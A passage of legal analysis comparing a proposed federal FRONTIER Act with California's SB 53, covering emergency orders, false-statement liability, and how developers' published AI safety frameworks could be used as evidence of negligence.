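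An emergency order would be specific. The Secretary would have to describe the conduct that caused the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any correction that would solve the problem. A company would therefore know what it had to do to avoid penalties of $10 million a day or, if its staff disobeyed wilfully, prison for them. But it could not know before release whether an order would follow. Anthropic's draft would reduce that uncertainty by requiring a judge's decision before the halt instead of after it.

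The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements is also narrower than California's, because it applies only when a developer "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. The act also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but someone who knows that a statement is false can hardly be making it in good faith. A company that carelessly published a false claim about its filter, believing it to be true, might therefore break California's law but not the federal one.

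### Published plans as evidence of carelessness

The new state laws all leave ordinary negligence law in place, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that do not target AI developers. Someone hurt by a frontier model could still sue, and the published plans would help their case.

A company's own safety rules are evidence of what a careful company would do. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a crash with a police car on an emergency call, the California Supreme Court held that the jury should have been allowed to see the police department's rules on such driving. The rules were relevant but did not settle whether the officer was careless. Plaintiffs could make the same use of a framework that SB 53 requires a developer to publish, and they would not need a court order to get it.

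SB 53 might help plaintiffs more than that. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a large developer that breaks its framework also violates the statute.

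Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will attack a filter for 400 hours, then stops them after 150 to meet a launch date. A terrorist later gets past the filter with a trick that the experts would probably have found. The victims could ask the court to presume that the company was careless, and the company would have to show that it had done what a sensible person trying to obey the law would do. Its lawyers would argue that SB 53 was meant to inform the public, not to set a standard of care, and that the legislature chose fines of at most $1 million as the remedy. That argument is reasonable, since the act mostly concerns disclosure. The victims could answer that the legislature would not have made companies follow their safety plans if it only wanted to inform the public.

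The plans can also help a developer in court if it kept every promise and promised as much as its rivals, although under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could still find the whole industry careless.

A developer's lawyers will notice that a specific promise is riskier than a vague one, which leaves room to argue. SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not require promises that an outsider could easily check, and it does not let a state agency set minimum contents for the frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write the first minimum requirements and would have to review them every year.
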